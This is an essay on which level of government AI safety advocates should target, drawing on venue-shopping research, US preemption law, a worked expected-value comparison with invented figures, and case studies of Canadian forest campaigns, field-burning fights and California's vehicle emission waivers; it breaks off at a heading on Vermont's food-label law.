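# Choosing the level of government for AI safety advocacy

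## Venue shopping, preemption and how to compare levels of government

AI safety advocates try to persuade governments to regulate the most powerful AI systems, mainly by placing duties on frontier developers, the companies that train them. They often demand that each developer publish a safety framework, its plan for finding and reducing the risk that a model contributes to mass death or to damage on a comparable scale. Advocates can take this demand to a city council, a state legislature, the US Congress, a federal agency, a court or a supranational body such as the European Union. Political scientists call any institution with authority to decide an issue a venue, and the search for the most favourable one venue shopping.

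The level of government affects how soon a law passes and how long it lasts, as well as the odds of winning. A state law may pass quickly and then be preempted by a federal one, while a federal law may last for decades but take many years to pass, if it passes at all. Most research on how advocates handle this problem predates AI and concerns forests, farm smoke and pesticides. It is still useful because the legislatures, agencies and courts are largely the same.

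### Widening a fight and moving it

E. E. Schattschneider, an American political scientist, argued in *The Semisovereign People* (1960) that the outcome of a political fight depends heavily on who joins it. Sarah Pralle's *Branching Out, Digging In* (2006), a study of forest politics, explains how this affects each side's tactics. Outsiders who are losing benefit from drawing in onlookers, since a larger crowd can upset the balance of power, while those who are winning benefit from keeping the fight small.

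In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones described policy monopolies, small circles of officials and interest groups that control both the public image of a problem and access to the decisions about it. An outsider can challenge the image, for example by presenting farm smoke as a health problem when farmers present it as a normal part of farming, or take the issue to an institution the monopoly doesn't control. The two strategies depend on each other, because an argument that fails in a legislature full of farmers may succeed at a health agency.

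AI rules may still attract wide public attention, although technical subjects tend to stay with small circles of experts. Pralle notes that nuclear power was technical and still aroused wide public opposition in the United States, while the rescue of the savings and loan industry took enormous public subsidies and never figured prominently on the public agenda. Baumgartner's earlier study of thirty French education debates found that the objective size of an issue had very little effect on whether it drew wide attention or was settled by a few experts.

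Pralle (2003), in *Venue Shopping, Political Strategy, and Policy Change*, supports Baumgartner and Jones's theory but argues that groups do not always survey every institution and pick the best, as the theory can suggest. Groups often try a venue with little prior calculation. They also choose venues to serve their own organisation's needs and identity, and not only to advance a policy. The Wilderness Committee, described in Stefanick's (2001) *Baby Stumpy and the War in the Woods*, fits this point. It was the largest conservation organisation native to British Columbia and had the money and maturity for quiet lobbying, but it stayed with confrontation and media campaigns. Groups may also change venue because they have come to understand the problem differently, and not only because the new venue offers a short-term advantage. Pralle argues that these factors determine how often groups change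 venue, and so how fast policy changes.

### The Canadian forest campaign

Pralle's own case is the campaign to protect old-growth forest in British Columbia. In the spring of 1993 the provincial government opened much of Clayoquot Sound, on the west coast of Vancouver Island, to logging. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that the government had bought shares in MacMillan Bloedel, the province's dominant forestry company, weeks before it decided to let the company log two-thirds of an 864,000-acre tract. Forestry was central to the provincial economy, and Stefanick notes that environmental groups had historically had no place in forestry decisions. This was a clear example of a policy monopoly, since the government owned stock in a company it regulated.

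Activists therefore sought support abroad. According to the Ancient Forest Alliance's *Clayoquot protest 20 years ago transformed face of environmentalism*, Garth Lenz and Valerie Langer, two campaigners from the village of Tofino, flew to Europe about five months before that summer's protests. They tried to interest organisations in Britain, Germany and Austria in the forest, then urged them to press large paper buyers to cancel contracts with suppliers in British Columbia. Greenpeace International joined the campaign. Back in Canada, protesters blockaded a logging road day after day. The Friends of Clayoquot Sound (FOCS) counts 856 arrests and 12,000 participants. Stefanick puts the arrests at more than 800 and calls the protest the largest act of civil disobedience in Canadian history. Campaigners then took the stump of a 390-year-old red cedar on tour around Canada and Europe.

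Foreign buyers had no authority over forests in British Columbia and could decide only what they themselves bought, so in the strict sense they were not a venue. Campaigners changed what European readers and shoppers thought of the wood, which worried publishers and retailers, whose orders mattered to a province that depended on exports. MacKenzie, in *The German Environmental Movement and B.C. Forestry Practices*, examined every German group active on the issue between 1991 and 1994. With little access to officials in British Columbia, these groups lobbied for international forestry rules and tried to influence German consumers. Several German publishers cancelled orders with the province's paper makers or said they were willing to. Greenpeace's undated pamphlet *The Chain of Destruction*, an account of its own success, lists larger companies that cancelled contracts or decided to stop using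 ancient-forest wood, including the British home-improvement chains B&Q and Do It All and the German mail-order firm Otto.

The effect of the foreign pressure is hard to isolate. MacKenzie credits the threat of boycotts with helping the provincial government bring forest companies into line with its reforms, including a new Forest Practices Code. But she did not set out to measure the campaign's success, and the New Democratic Party had promised such a code before it took office in 1991. The evidence of an effect on MacMillan Bloedel is somewhat stronger. *Firm-level Sustainable Forest Management Responses to Environmental Pressures in British Columbia*, a working paper by Cashore, Vertinsky and Raizada (1999), describes MacMillan Bloedel as dismissive of outside pressure until the crisis of summer 1993. In 1998 the company announced that it would stop clear-cutting old-growth forest and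 seek an environmental label for its products.

Legal protection came more slowly. The parties reached an agreement on logging in the Sound in 1999, six years after the arrests. Greenpeace and others had meanwhile used the same method in a neighbouring campaign; the Global Nonviolent Action Database's *Greenpeace and others pressure international buyers, protect Great Bear Rainforest, Canada, 1994-2001* records a demand to preserve eighty undeveloped watersheds. Some 76,000 hectares of Clayoquot Sound gained permanent protection only when the Government of British Columbia (2024) announced ten new conservancies in partnership with the Ahousaht and Tla-o-qui-aht First Nations, thirty-one years after the blockades.

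Pralle compares this history with a dispute in northern California over four times as much land. There a local coalition, the Quincy Library Group, negotiated a forest plan between loggers and some environmentalists and took it to Congress. Opponents failed to interest the press, and they interested the national environmental organisations only late. The coalition kept the conflict small and held the advantage, though its compromise later broke down and ended up in court.

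Opponents can copy a successful method. Stefanick reports that by 1997 foresters had kept two Greenpeace ships in Vancouver harbour for a week, and loggers and their families had put up a 200-person blockade against an activist training camp. In *The Mouse That Roared* (2006), a study of the Canadian municipal movement against lawn and garden pesticides, Pralle concludes that groups work to keep issues out of venues they dislike as well as to move them into venues they like, and that a change of venue can backfire. In *Timing and Sequence in Agenda Setting and Policy Change* (2006), she compares the Canadian pesticide fight with its American counterpart and attributes their different outcomes largely to which side organised first and when each change of venue happened.

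### How groups actually choose

The economic view of venue choice comes from the political scientist John Chubb. *Finding the Weak Link* (Greene and Heberlig 2002) summarises it as the idea that a group lobbies where it can have the greatest marginal effect on policy for the lowest marginal cost. For most groups that means the legislature, because a new statute changes more than any later adjustment by an agency. Only groups with considerable resources can go on to lobby the agency that carries out the law. Greene and Heberlig add that much lobbying is defensive, so groups often lobby wherever their opponents are already active, even if the venue is unfriendly.

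Money predicts less than this would suggest. *Playing the Field* (Constantelos, 2010) surveyed 98 business, trade and professional associations in Michigan and Ontario during the economic crisis of 2008–2009. Neither an association's financial resources nor the severity of the crisis predicted how often it lobbied or which level of government it approached. The importance of each level and the party that controlled it did. The sample contained no citizen groups, so the finding may not apply to a small nonprofit. By contrast, *Shopping in the political arena*, a survey of charter-school advocates in three states, found that resources limited how many venues a group could work in.

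The closest match to a new safety organisation's situation is a pair of campaigns to stop grass-seed farmers from burning their fields after harvest, which sent smoke into Spokane, Washington, and Coeur d'Alene, Idaho. Ley and Weber (2015) reconstructed both campaigns from 35 interviews and local archives in *The Adaptive Venue Shopping Framework*. They argue that a new group chooses a venue by weighing its own political, legal and technical resources, its opponents' resources, and how open each venue is to its way of describing the problem. If the first choice fails, the group brings what it has learned and the allies it has gained to the next venue.

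In Idaho, a group called Safe Air for Everyone opposed field burning and had about 400 members in 2002. The growers had only about fifty farms, but they had strong allies in the state legislature, which in 1999 had given control of field burning to the agriculture department. The group's best asset was its volunteer lawyers. It sued in federal court under a hazardous-waste law and lost, because the judge held that farmers reuse the burned residue and so do not discard it. During the appeal, it met lawyers from the environmental law group Earthjustice, and together they found a flaw in the state's case, which was that Idaho's federally approved clean-air plan from 1972 did not list field burning as an allowed source of pollution. The legislature hurriedly amended the plan in 2005 and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approved the change, but a federal appeals court found that approval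 arbitrary. Facing more litigation, the state brokered a compromise, and in March 2008 the legislature unanimously passed a smoke programme under the environment department.

Washington's campaigners had fewer lawyers and began by negotiating. Five years of talks between growers, health groups and officials produced almost nothing. In 1995, the growers persuaded the state legislature to take away the Spokane County air board's power to set burning seasons or forbid weekend burning, but the board could still limit how many acres farmers burned. A new group, Save Our Summers, filled the board's meetings and brought in local doctors, and late that year the board voted 3–2 to phase out burning by cutting the acreage over seven years. The state's Department of Ecology, whose staff knew the research on fine particles, ended bluegrass burning statewide in 1998.

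Ley and Weber treat their results as hypotheses, which is right because they studied only two cases, both successful. We can't tell from these cases how many small groups adapted just as cleverly and lost.

### Who can follow an issue upward

Schattschneider thought that moving a fight to the national level lets in people whom local politics excludes. Miller (2007), in *The Representational Biases of Federalism*, replies that which interests can use which venues is an empirical question, and her evidence suggests that moving up can disadvantage citizen groups. Her unpublished draft *What's the Matter with American Politics* reanalyses data on registered lobbies and finds that citizen groups make up 135 of the 2,824 organisations that lobby in more than one state (4.7 percent). Of the 32 groups registered in nearly every state, 23 represent business. By contrast, Miller cites a study of Massachusetts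 in which neighbourhood and citywide citizen groups made up more than half of the active groups in three suburbs and nearly half in five urban communities. The local and multi-state figures count different things, so the wide gap between them is only indicative.

Miller attributes this to cost. Organising many people around a shared benefit is hard in one place, and lobbying in each further capital adds expense without making a win elsewhere more valuable. When an issue moves to a higher level of government, the groups that raised it may therefore be left behind. Miller thinks large, poorly funded groups would do best with a single legislature to lobby, because the burden comes from having to be present at every level at once. She therefore does not conclude that citizens should keep to local politics.

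Others see the many levels of government as an opportunity. The legal scholars Heather Gerken and Joshua Revesz have urged progressives to use state and local governments to resist Washington and shape national policy. Miller disputes their case in *Federalism is unlikely to save progressive politics*.

Another argument for the national level does not depend on citizens finding it easier to enter. *The Distortion Gap* (Moore and Giovinazzo, 2011) compares how well each level satisfies voters when an interest group can capture some states' politicians. Suppose that voters in 90 percent of states want policy A, while an industry wants policy B everywhere and can control the politicians of 40 percent of states. If each state decides for itself, 64 percent of states get what their voters want: the 54 percent that want A and have free politicians, plus the 10 percent that wanted B anyway. If a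 national legislature decides by majority, and the industry controls the same 40 percent of states' representatives there, A wins by 54 to 46 and 90 percent of states get what their voters want.

The advantage of a national rule can vanish abruptly. If the industry controls half the states, A gets only 45 percent of the national vote and B becomes law everywhere. That satisfies 10 percent of states, compared with 55 percent under separate state laws. Moore and Giovinazzo therefore recommend national rules only where strong interest groups are moderately common and clash with large majorities. Their model leaves out cases where both levels make rules, and in practice those cases raise the question of which rule prevails.

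### Preemption

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. States have a similar and usually broader power over their cities and counties, as in the case of Spokane's air board. In the European Union, EU law takes precedence over conflicting national law, and groups can lobby EU institutions directly or through their national government.

To distinguish the kinds of preemption, suppose Congress passes a Model Safety Act requiring every frontier developer to publish its safety framework once a year. Suppose also that one state already requires publication every six months.

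Preemption is express when the Act contains a sentence that displaces state law, such as "no state may enforce a law on the safety of frontier models". That sentence would displace the six-month rule, and any lawsuit would be about what the sentence covers. Conflict preemption doesn't require such a sentence. If the Act is silent, a company can publish every six months and satisfy both governments, so the state rule probably survives. But if the Act orders companies to keep the security chapter confidential while the state orders them to publish it, no company can obey both, and federal law overrides the state's. Courts can also find a conflict when a state law obstructs the purpose of a federal one, and because judges must infer that purpose, the outcome is harder to predict. Courts sometimes also conclude that federal regulation is so thorough that it leaves states no room to regulate in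 that field.

How much state law the Act displaces depends on whether it sets a floor or a ceiling. If it sets a floor, annual publication is the minimum and the six-month rule stands, whereas a ceiling would make annual publication the most that any state may demand. Congress can soften a ceiling with a savings clause, which lists the state laws it leaves standing, or with a sunset, a date on which the ceiling expires unless Congress renews it. The harshest form of preemption for advocates is a moratorium, which bans state AI laws for a set period without putting a federal duty in their place. Companies that want a ceiling usually object to a patchwork of different state laws that bind the same company, and industries have often sought federal rules for this reason.

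Gordon and Landa (2020) model the politics of federal floors and point out that a state's ability to make up for a weak national policy depends on that policy's scope. Where federal regulation is lax, a state that wants more can still add its own. Advocates in a strict state can therefore accept a modest federal floor, since they keep their state's stronger rules. Under a ceiling, the same modest bill could override every state rule that goes beyond it. So the same advocate may have good reason to support one bill and oppose another that places identical duties on developers.

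### Four tests for a venue

Speed is the time from the introduction of the first bill to the day companies must comply. The signing date is a poor substitute because many laws take effect a year or more later. Court and agency campaigns need an equivalent starting point. By that measure, the Idaho campaign took six years, from its first lawsuit in February 2002 to the law of March 2008, and the Washington group took about three, from its founding in May 1995 to the statewide ban.

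Durability is the number of years a duty stays in force before repeal, expiry, a court ruling or a higher law ends it. Durability alone doesn't show whether a duty is effective. Idaho's 1972 clean-air plan stayed in force for more than three decades, but it was close to useless for most of that time, while the legislature repealed the state's burning rules and gave oversight to a department that promoted farming. The plan was still the basis on which the case was eventually won, because the state could not change it without federal approval.

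Expertise means, first, the number of staff with relevant technical training who work on the subject in the legislature or the enforcing agency. It also means access, such as the legal power to demand a developer's documents or test its models, and an institution can have either without the other.

Preemption risk is the chance that a higher level of government displaces a law during the law's expected life. An advocate can estimate it by checking whether the higher level has the legal power to preempt, whether a bill to use that power is advancing, and whether that bill would set a minimum standard or bar stricter laws.

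Congress enacts roughly 2 percent of the bills its members introduce; in 2023 and 2024 it passed fewer than 300 laws out of some 16,000 bills. This rate understates how much legislation passes, because leaders fold many small bills into a few large ones. State legislatures together enact something like a fifth of their bills, though California enacts around two in five and New York fewer than one in ten. Congress has about 15,000 staff in members' offices and committees, as well as research agencies such as the Congressional Research Service and the Government Accountability Office. The fifty state legislatures have around 30,000 staff between them. California and New York employ more than 2,000 each, while the smallest legislatures have a few dozen permanent staff. Few staff at either level know much about machine learning.

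### A simple formula

The tests can point in different directions. One rough way to combine them is to multiply four quantities: the chance of enactment, the share of frontier developers the law would bind, the expected years in force, and the strength of enforcement on a scale from 0 to 1. The result is the expected number of years for which the whole industry is under a fully enforced duty. Every number in the table is invented.

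| | State law | Federal law |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of enactment | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Share of developers bound | 1 | 1 |
| Expected years in force | 3 | 8 |
| Strength of enforcement | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Product | 0.75 | 0.96 |

The state's share is 1 because the estimate assumes a large state whose market no developer would give up. A small state's share could be lower. Preemption risk affects the estimate of years in force, and is the main reason the state law is assumed to last three years and the federal law eight. Expertise affects the estimate of enforcement.

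On these numbers the federal campaign is worth somewhat more, but the order reverses if the federal chance drops from 0.15 to below about 0.12, since 0.12 × 8 × 0.8 is roughly 0.77. An advocate who started from the base rates, 2 percent for Congress and 20 percent for a state, would get 0.13 for the federal law and 0.30 for the state law. Using 0.15 assumes a bill with unusual backing, which the advocate should be able to name.

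Speed can also reverse the result. Suppose the advocate cares mostly about the next five years, and the state law would bind after one year and the federal law after three. The state law still has three useful years, but the federal law has only two, so the federal law's value drops to 0.15 × 2 × 0.8 = 0.24. People who expect very dangerous systems soon should therefore weigh venues differently from people who expect them in twenty years, even if they agree about every law.

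The formula must also account for how each law affects laws at other levels of government. If the state law has already passed, its three years at half strength are worth 1.5. A federal law that sets a ceiling would bring 8 × 0.8 = 6.4 and remove that 1.5, for a net gain of 4.9, or 0.74 after multiplying by the 0.15 chance of enactment. That is still worth having, but with enforcement below about 0.19, the same ceiling would leave the public worse off than the state law it replaced. A moratorium lasting at least three years would bring nothing and remove the full 1.5.

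City laws also sometimes prompt a state to act and sometimes take the place of a state law, and state laws can have the same effects on Congress. If passing the state law raised the chance of a federal floor from 0.15 to 0.20, the state campaign would gain 0.5 × 0.05 × 6.4 = 0.16, for a total of 0.91. A rise of seven percentage points instead of five would put the state campaign ahead of the federal one.

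The calculation omits cost, which is central to Chubb's rule. If the federal campaign costs three times as much, its 0.96 falls to 0.32 per unit of money spent, and the state campaign is much better value. Miller's figures suggest that citizen groups often face a cost difference of this kind. The calculation also treats its inputs as independent, but a law with serious penalties attracts more opposition. If raising the state law's enforcement from 0.5 to 0.8 cut its chance of passage from 0.5 to 0.3, the product would be 0.72, slightly less than for the weaker bill.

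## Car emissions: California's special right to set stricter standards

Under the US Clean Air Act, California is the only state that may write its own exhaust standards for new cars. It needs a waiver from the EPA to enforce them, because federal law would otherwise override them. Once California has a waiver, other states may copy its standard. The arrangement dates from 1967, and for most of that time it let advocates win rules in California that were stricter than the federal ones. Since 2019, two Trump administrations and a Republican Congress have tried to stop this.

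### How the exception arose

Smog became a serious problem in Los Angeles in the 1940s, and in the 1950s scientists identified car exhaust as a major source. Kenneth Hahn, a Los Angeles County supervisor, began writing to car company presidents in 1953, urging them to fit pollution controls voluntarily. In April 1965 he took the matter to President Lyndon Johnson (Hahn, 1965).

By then California had acted alone. A 1960 statute, quoted in *Control of Automobile Emissions*, ordered a state department to hold public hearings and set vehicle standards that would protect health and prevent irritation to the senses. The state required exhaust controls on cars of the 1966 model year. These controls and a device that recycled crankcase fumes cut a typical car's hydrocarbon emissions from about 1.5 pounds a day to 0.5. *Before the Muskie Act*, Ate Up With Motor's history of the early rules, describes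 many problems and disappointing results, which led the state to tighten its standards and extend them to more pollutants.

Congress passed its first law on car emissions in 1965, and the law had no clause displacing state rules. States other than California then became more active in regulating emissions, and carmakers faced what a federal appeals court later called "an anarchic patchwork of federal and state regulatory programs". The carmakers wanted one national standard. According to the encyclopedia entry *National Emissions Standards Act (1965)*, they also objected to special treatment for California because they would have to meet different rules in different markets.

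The Air Quality Act of 1967 gave carmakers most of what they wanted. It barred every state from setting emission standards for new vehicles but let California apply for a waiver. An attempt in the House of Representatives to weaken this exception failed. Stanford's *California's Vehicle Emissions Fight Continues 50-Year Struggle* describes the attempt as Detroit's effort to force California to submit. George Murphy, a Republican senator from California, argued that his state would be a "testing agent" for the whole country. The law doesn't name California, but it exempts any state that had adopted its own exhaust standards before 30 March 1966, and only California had.

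### How the waiver works

The California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air regulator, adopts a standard and must then determine that the state's standards, taken together, protect public health at least as well as the federal ones. If the federal limit were 10 units for each of two pollutants, California could set limits of 4 for the first and 11 for the second, and still argue that its standards protect people better overall.

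The EPA then holds a hearing and takes comments. It can refuse the waiver only if it finds that California's determination was arbitrary, that the state does not need its own standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions", or that the standards conflict with the federal act's requirements, such as giving manufacturers enough time to comply. The burden of proof falls on the waiver's opponents. The EPA has granted more than a hundred waivers and refused only one in full, according to Judge Beryl Howell's September 2026 opinion in *California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia.

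In 1977 Congress added section 177, which lets other states adopt California's standards without a waiver of their own. Their standards must be identical to California's, and both states must give manufacturers two years' notice. By May 2025, seventeen states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least some of California's standards. CARB estimates that the states following its standards account for 39.7 percent of new registrations of cars and light trucks, and 25.4 percent of new heavy vehicles.

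Because other states must copy California's standards exactly, a manufacturer faces at most two standards, the federal one and California's, rather than eighteen. An advocate in Vermont, for example, cannot ask for a standard designed for Vermont but can ask the state to adopt one that CARB's engineers have already written and defended.

### Why carmakers turned to Congress

E. Donald Elliott, Bruce Ackerman and John Millian tried to explain in *Toward a Theory of Statutory Evolution* (1985) why Congress passed strong environmental laws when environmentalists had little organised presence in Washington. They argued that environmentalists won first in states and cities, where organising was easier, and that these wins frightened national industries. An industry may prefer no regulation, but when state laws become inconsistent with one another or get steadily stricter, it will ask for a federal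 law in the hope of displacing them.

The events of 1965 to 1967 fit this well. The carmakers had resisted Hahn's appeals for a voluntary fix for over a decade, and their interest in a federal standard grew as the states became active. But they did not get the full ceiling they wanted, and Congress later tightened the federal standard. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required cuts of about 90 percent in the main pollutants from new cars within roughly five years. Elliott and his co-authors attribute this to President Richard Nixon and Senator Edmund Muskie, a likely rival for the presidency, trying to outdo each other to win credit for protecting the air. An industry that asks Congress to take over an issue therefore cannot be sure of controlling what Congress does later.

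Johnston (2014), in *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization*, disputes that a failure of state regulation explains the federal laws of the 1970s. States were already regulating air pollution wherever people noticed it. Johnston argues that older industrial states wanted federal minimum standards because these raised costs for less developed states competing with them for factories. This theory is more convincing for factories than for cars. A federal limit on factory smoke makes moving a factory to a cleaner state less attractive, but an exhaust standard applies to every car sold in a state, wherever it was built. For cars, manufacturers' wish to avoid many different product rules is the simpler explanation.

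### The California effect

In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel coined the term "California effect" for the tendency of a large market with strict standards to raise standards elsewhere. A producer must meet the strict standard to keep selling in that market. Having paid to do so, it may prefer to build everything to that standard, and it gains an advantage over its rivals if its home government adopts the same rule. Vogel's examples include German carmakers, which already fitted catalytic converters to cars for the American market and so had less to fear from strict European limits than their French and Italian competitors.

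& the West, a Stanford publication, applied the idea to the United States in 2019. It reported that states using California's rules bought about a third of all cars and that carmakers did not design for different standards, so California's rules had become the national standard in practice. This does not describe the whole period, because manufacturers sold separate versions for years. In a 1993 case about New York's decision to copy California, a federal court accepted that New York's dealers would be able to sell only cars certified for California, a restriction that would have meant nothing if every car already met California's rules. A big market was therefore not always enough to change what manufacturers sold elsewhere.

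California's standards spread more reliably through federal law than through carmakers choosing to sell one version nationwide. The federal government largely borrowed its first emission standards from California. In 1988 the state required new cars to carry on-board diagnostic systems, which detect faults in the emission controls, two years before Congress required them nationwide. In both cases, California's experience gave Congress or a federal agency evidence that manufacturers could meet the rule. Advocates who hope for a California effect should therefore ask whether companies will find it cheaper to have one product, and also whether a federal regulator is likely to copy the rule. A regulator can do so even when companies would rather keep two products.

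### Greenhouse gases, 2002–2022

In 2002 California passed a law to limit greenhouse gases from cars. Over a dozen states moved to adopt its standards, and carmakers sued. The EPA under President George W. Bush refused the waiver California needed to enforce the standards, the only full refusal on record.

DeShazo and Freeman (2007), writing in *Timing and Form of Federal Regulation* during that dispute, argue that state climate rules can lead both sides to demand federal regulation at the same time. Environmentalists and the leading states want a federal standard to spread the cost and bring in states that are doing nothing, while industry wants to prevent further state rules. The resulting federal law could be a floor or a ceiling, depending on which side prevails. One state alone might not have had this effect on carmakers, but a dozen states acting together through section 177 made separate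 treatment of California much less attractive.

In May 2009, President Barack Obama announced a federal programme for model years 2012 to 2016 that raised average fuel economy to about 35.5 miles per gallon. As part of the deal, carmakers agreed to drop their lawsuits, and California agreed to treat cars that met the federal standard as meeting its own. The EPA granted the disputed waiver in July. Legal Planet's *Have We Begun the Third Age of Climate Law?* (2023) describes the Obama administration as following the direction California had set for vehicles.

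This is good evidence for DeShazo and Freeman's theory, but Chrysler entered bankruptcy a few weeks before the announcement and General Motors about two weeks after it, and both depended on federal rescue money. State pressure explains why carmakers wanted one standard, but they may have accepted that particular standard partly because they needed the government's help. The theory also did not hold for the wider economy, since a national limit on greenhouse gases passed the House in 2009 but never passed the Senate. Johnston's plausible explanation is that most states relied heavily on coal or gas and would have lost from such a law in the short and medium term.

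In January 2013 the EPA granted a waiver for California's Advanced Clean Cars programme. The programme limited smog and soot, required a 34 percent cut in carbon dioxide from new light vehicles between model years 2016 and 2025, and required manufacturers to sell some zero-emission vehicles.

The first Trump administration withdrew the greenhouse-gas and zero-emission parts of California's waiver in September 2019, relying mainly on a fuel economy law rather than the Clean Air Act. Legal Planet's *Members of Congress Oppose Trump Administration’s Attempt* (2020) explains that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) concluded that the 1975 law preempted California's standards, and the EPA used that conclusion to justify the withdrawal. The argument was that a car's carbon dioxide comes from the fuel it burns, so limiting carbon dioxide in effect limits fuel use. A state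 with permission under one federal law can therefore still face preemption under another passed for a different purpose.

Honda, Ford, Volvo, BMW and Volkswagen made their own agreements with California to keep cutting emissions. They had already invested in cleaner fleets and expected demand for electric cars to grow. General Motors and Toyota instead backed the Trump administration in court, then withdrew from the case after Trump lost the 2020 election. The five agreements are among the best evidence for Vogel's theory, because these companies accepted strict rules when federal law no longer obliged them to.

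Restoring the waiver took more than a year of the next presidency. CEI, a free-market think tank that opposes the waiver, notes that NHTSA had to repeal its reading of the 1975 law in December 2021 before the EPA could reinstate the 2013 waiver in March 2022. Fuel producers sued, but an appeals court held in 2024 that they had no standing, meaning no right to sue, because carmakers were unlikely to change their plans even if the waiver were struck down. The Supreme Court reversed the decision in 2025 and let the lawsuit continue.

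### Congress takes aim, 2025–2026

The second Trump administration used a method that would be harder to reverse. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets Congress cancel a new agency rule with a simple majority in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes. The agency may not then reissue the rule "in substantially the same form" unless a new law allows it. In February 2025 the EPA announced that it would send Congress three California waivers as if they were rules. One covered the state's plan to end sales of new gasoline-only cars by 2035, and the others covered zero-emission trucks and nitrogen oxides from heavy engines.

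The EPA had always treated waivers as orders, which decide one party's request, rather than as rules. The Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress on the question, and the Senate's parliamentarian agreed with that older view. Republican leaders bypassed them by having the Senate adopt its own interpretation of the procedure. The Senate narrowly passed the three resolutions, and Trump signed them on 12 June 2025. Toyota, General Motors and other carmakers had lobbied for relief from California's rules (Shepardson, 2026, *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules*).

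Elliott and his co-authors described a bargain in which an industry accepts a federal rule to escape state ones. That bargain no longer applied, because Washington was loosening its own vehicle rules at the same time and carmakers could hope for relief from both federal and state rules.

California and ten other states sued on the day of the signing. Their claims include that the EPA reclassified the waivers as a pretext and that the resolutions violate the separation of powers, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *California v. United States*. The federal government moved to dismiss the suit in September 2025, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Vehicle Emissions Standards*, but a dispute over who could join the case took up much of the following year. In July 2026 an appeals court ruled that three trade groups for carmakers and dealers had a right to take part. In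 a separate case, *Daimler Truck North America LLC*, the truck makers Daimler, International, PACCAR and Volvo rely on the resolutions to argue that California can no longer enforce its truck rules against them.

On 12 June 2026, the EPA sent Congress four more waivers that earlier administrations had granted between 2009 and 2024. They included the 2009 greenhouse-gas waiver, the 2013 clean-car waiver and its 2022 reinstatement, and one for small engines such as those in lawn mowers. In July it sent two more, for ships and harbour craft. Holt Edwards of the law firm Bracewell (2026) thought that going through Congress probably put the EPA on firmer legal ground than withdrawing the waivers itself.

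In the first ruling, on 2 September 2026, Howell issued a preliminary injunction ordering the EPA to restore the position that existed before June. She found that the agency could not tell Congress that the waivers were rules and then deny in court that it had reclassified anything. She also noted that fuel trade groups had relied in 2009 on the EPA's view that a waiver was not a rule, but later argued that it was a major rule. This change supports the claim in *Environmental Federalism as Forum Shopping* that activists and companies both choose legal principles about federal and state power largely for practical advantage.

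The EPA's appeal is pending. *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that Senate Majority Leader John Thune and other Republicans asked the appeals court on 4 November to overturn the injunction, but that the Senate has effectively run out of time to use the fast procedure on these waivers. In late 2026 the older waivers stand, for now, and the three that Congress cancelled in 2025 do not. The earlier suit, over those three, is still undecided and is probably harder for California. Howell could stop an agency before Congress voted, but the court in the earlier suit would have to set aside resolutions that both chambers passed and the president signed.

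### The case under the four tests

California's speed advantage has shrunk. Its first exhaust rules took about six years, from the 1960 statute to the 1966 models. The greenhouse-gas rules took about eight, from a bill introduced in 2001 to the waiver of 2009, partly because the state had to wait for a president who would approve them. CARB adopted the 2035 rule in August 2022 but didn't get its waiver until December 2024. Section 177 also requires states to give manufacturers two years' notice, though that period can overlap with other steps.

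California's right to apply for a waiver is 59 years old, but individual waivers have been much less durable. The greenhouse-gas part of the 2013 waiver was in force for less than seven years before the EPA withdrew it for two and a half years, and the waiver for the 2035 rule lasted under six months. An advocate estimating how long a California car rule will stay in force would do better to use figures like these than the age of the Clean Air Act. Carmakers plan models years ahead, so a rule that may end under the next president is also somewhat less effective while it is still law.

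The California Air Resources Board (CARB) is the strongest part of the case. California began controlling car pollution a decade before the federal government, and its right to set standards gave it a permanent reason to employ people who could write and test them. The board now has well over a thousand staff and its own vehicle laboratories. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University and a clean-transport nonprofit reported that some Volkswagen diesels emitted far more on the road than in official tests. CARB's engineers ran further tests and kept questioning the company, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had installed software to cheat. The admission depended not only on CARB's expertise but also on the power of CARB and the EPA to refuse to certify the company's next diesel models for sale.

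A state can evidently build technical capacity equal to a federal agency's, and federal regulators can come to depend on the state's expertise. But CARB took decades to build its capacity, and its early programme worked badly. A legislature that gives a new AI office a few staff and no power to test models copies only a small part of what made CARB effective.

Preemption risk is high, and advocates in Sacramento can do little about it. The federal government has used its preemption power twice since 2019, by two different legal methods, and it tried to extend the second method in 2026. California was long protected by the text of the 1967 exception and by presidents of both parties, who routinely granted waivers. The text has not changed since 2019, but waivers are no longer routine.

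### Where the comparison with AI fails

No AI law gives any state a waiver. If Congress passed a ceiling on AI safety rules, every state, including California, would lose its power to go further unless the bill included an exception. The carmakers' opponents won such an exception in 1967 because California already had working standards and could point to them during the debate. That is an argument for passing a state law before a federal bill arrives, although Congress still displaced other states' rules in 1967.

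The legal test for a waiver would also suit AI badly. California's claim rests on local conditions, mainly the smog that its mountains and weather trap over its cities. Opponents have long argued that climate change does not qualify because it affects every state. That objection would be stronger for the risk that an AI model helps someone cause mass deaths, because Californians face no more of that risk than other people. California could reply that many frontier developers are based there, but this makes them easier for the state to supervise without showing that its residents need special protection.

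Exhaust is also much easier to measure than the danger of an AI model. A regulator can measure a car's emissions in grams per mile and determine whether one standard is at least as protective as another. The danger of an AI model has no agreed unit, so a dispute over whether California's rules were stricter "in the aggregate" than federal ones might never end. A waiver that takes two years to obtain would also arrive after developers had replaced the models it was meant to cover.

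The California effect may be stronger for AI in one respect. A carmaker could build one version of a car for California and another for Ohio, but an AI developer trains a model once, and everyone can read what it publishes. If one state requires the developer to test a model before release or publish a safety framework for it, the test and the framework therefore cover the whole country. A state with such a rule doesn't need section 177 to extend its reach, as long as developers won't give up the state's market and Congress doesn't override the rule.

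## Food labels and chemicals: when state laws brought on federal ones

In the summer of 2016, President Barack Obama signed two laws on subjects that states had regulated first. One replaced Vermont's law on labels for genetically modified food. The other rewrote the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), the 1976 law on industrial chemicals. Industry supported both, which fits the theory that companies seek federal law to escape state law. Advocates lost the power to win stricter state rules on food labels, but they kept much of their power to win them on chemicals.

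### Vermont's label

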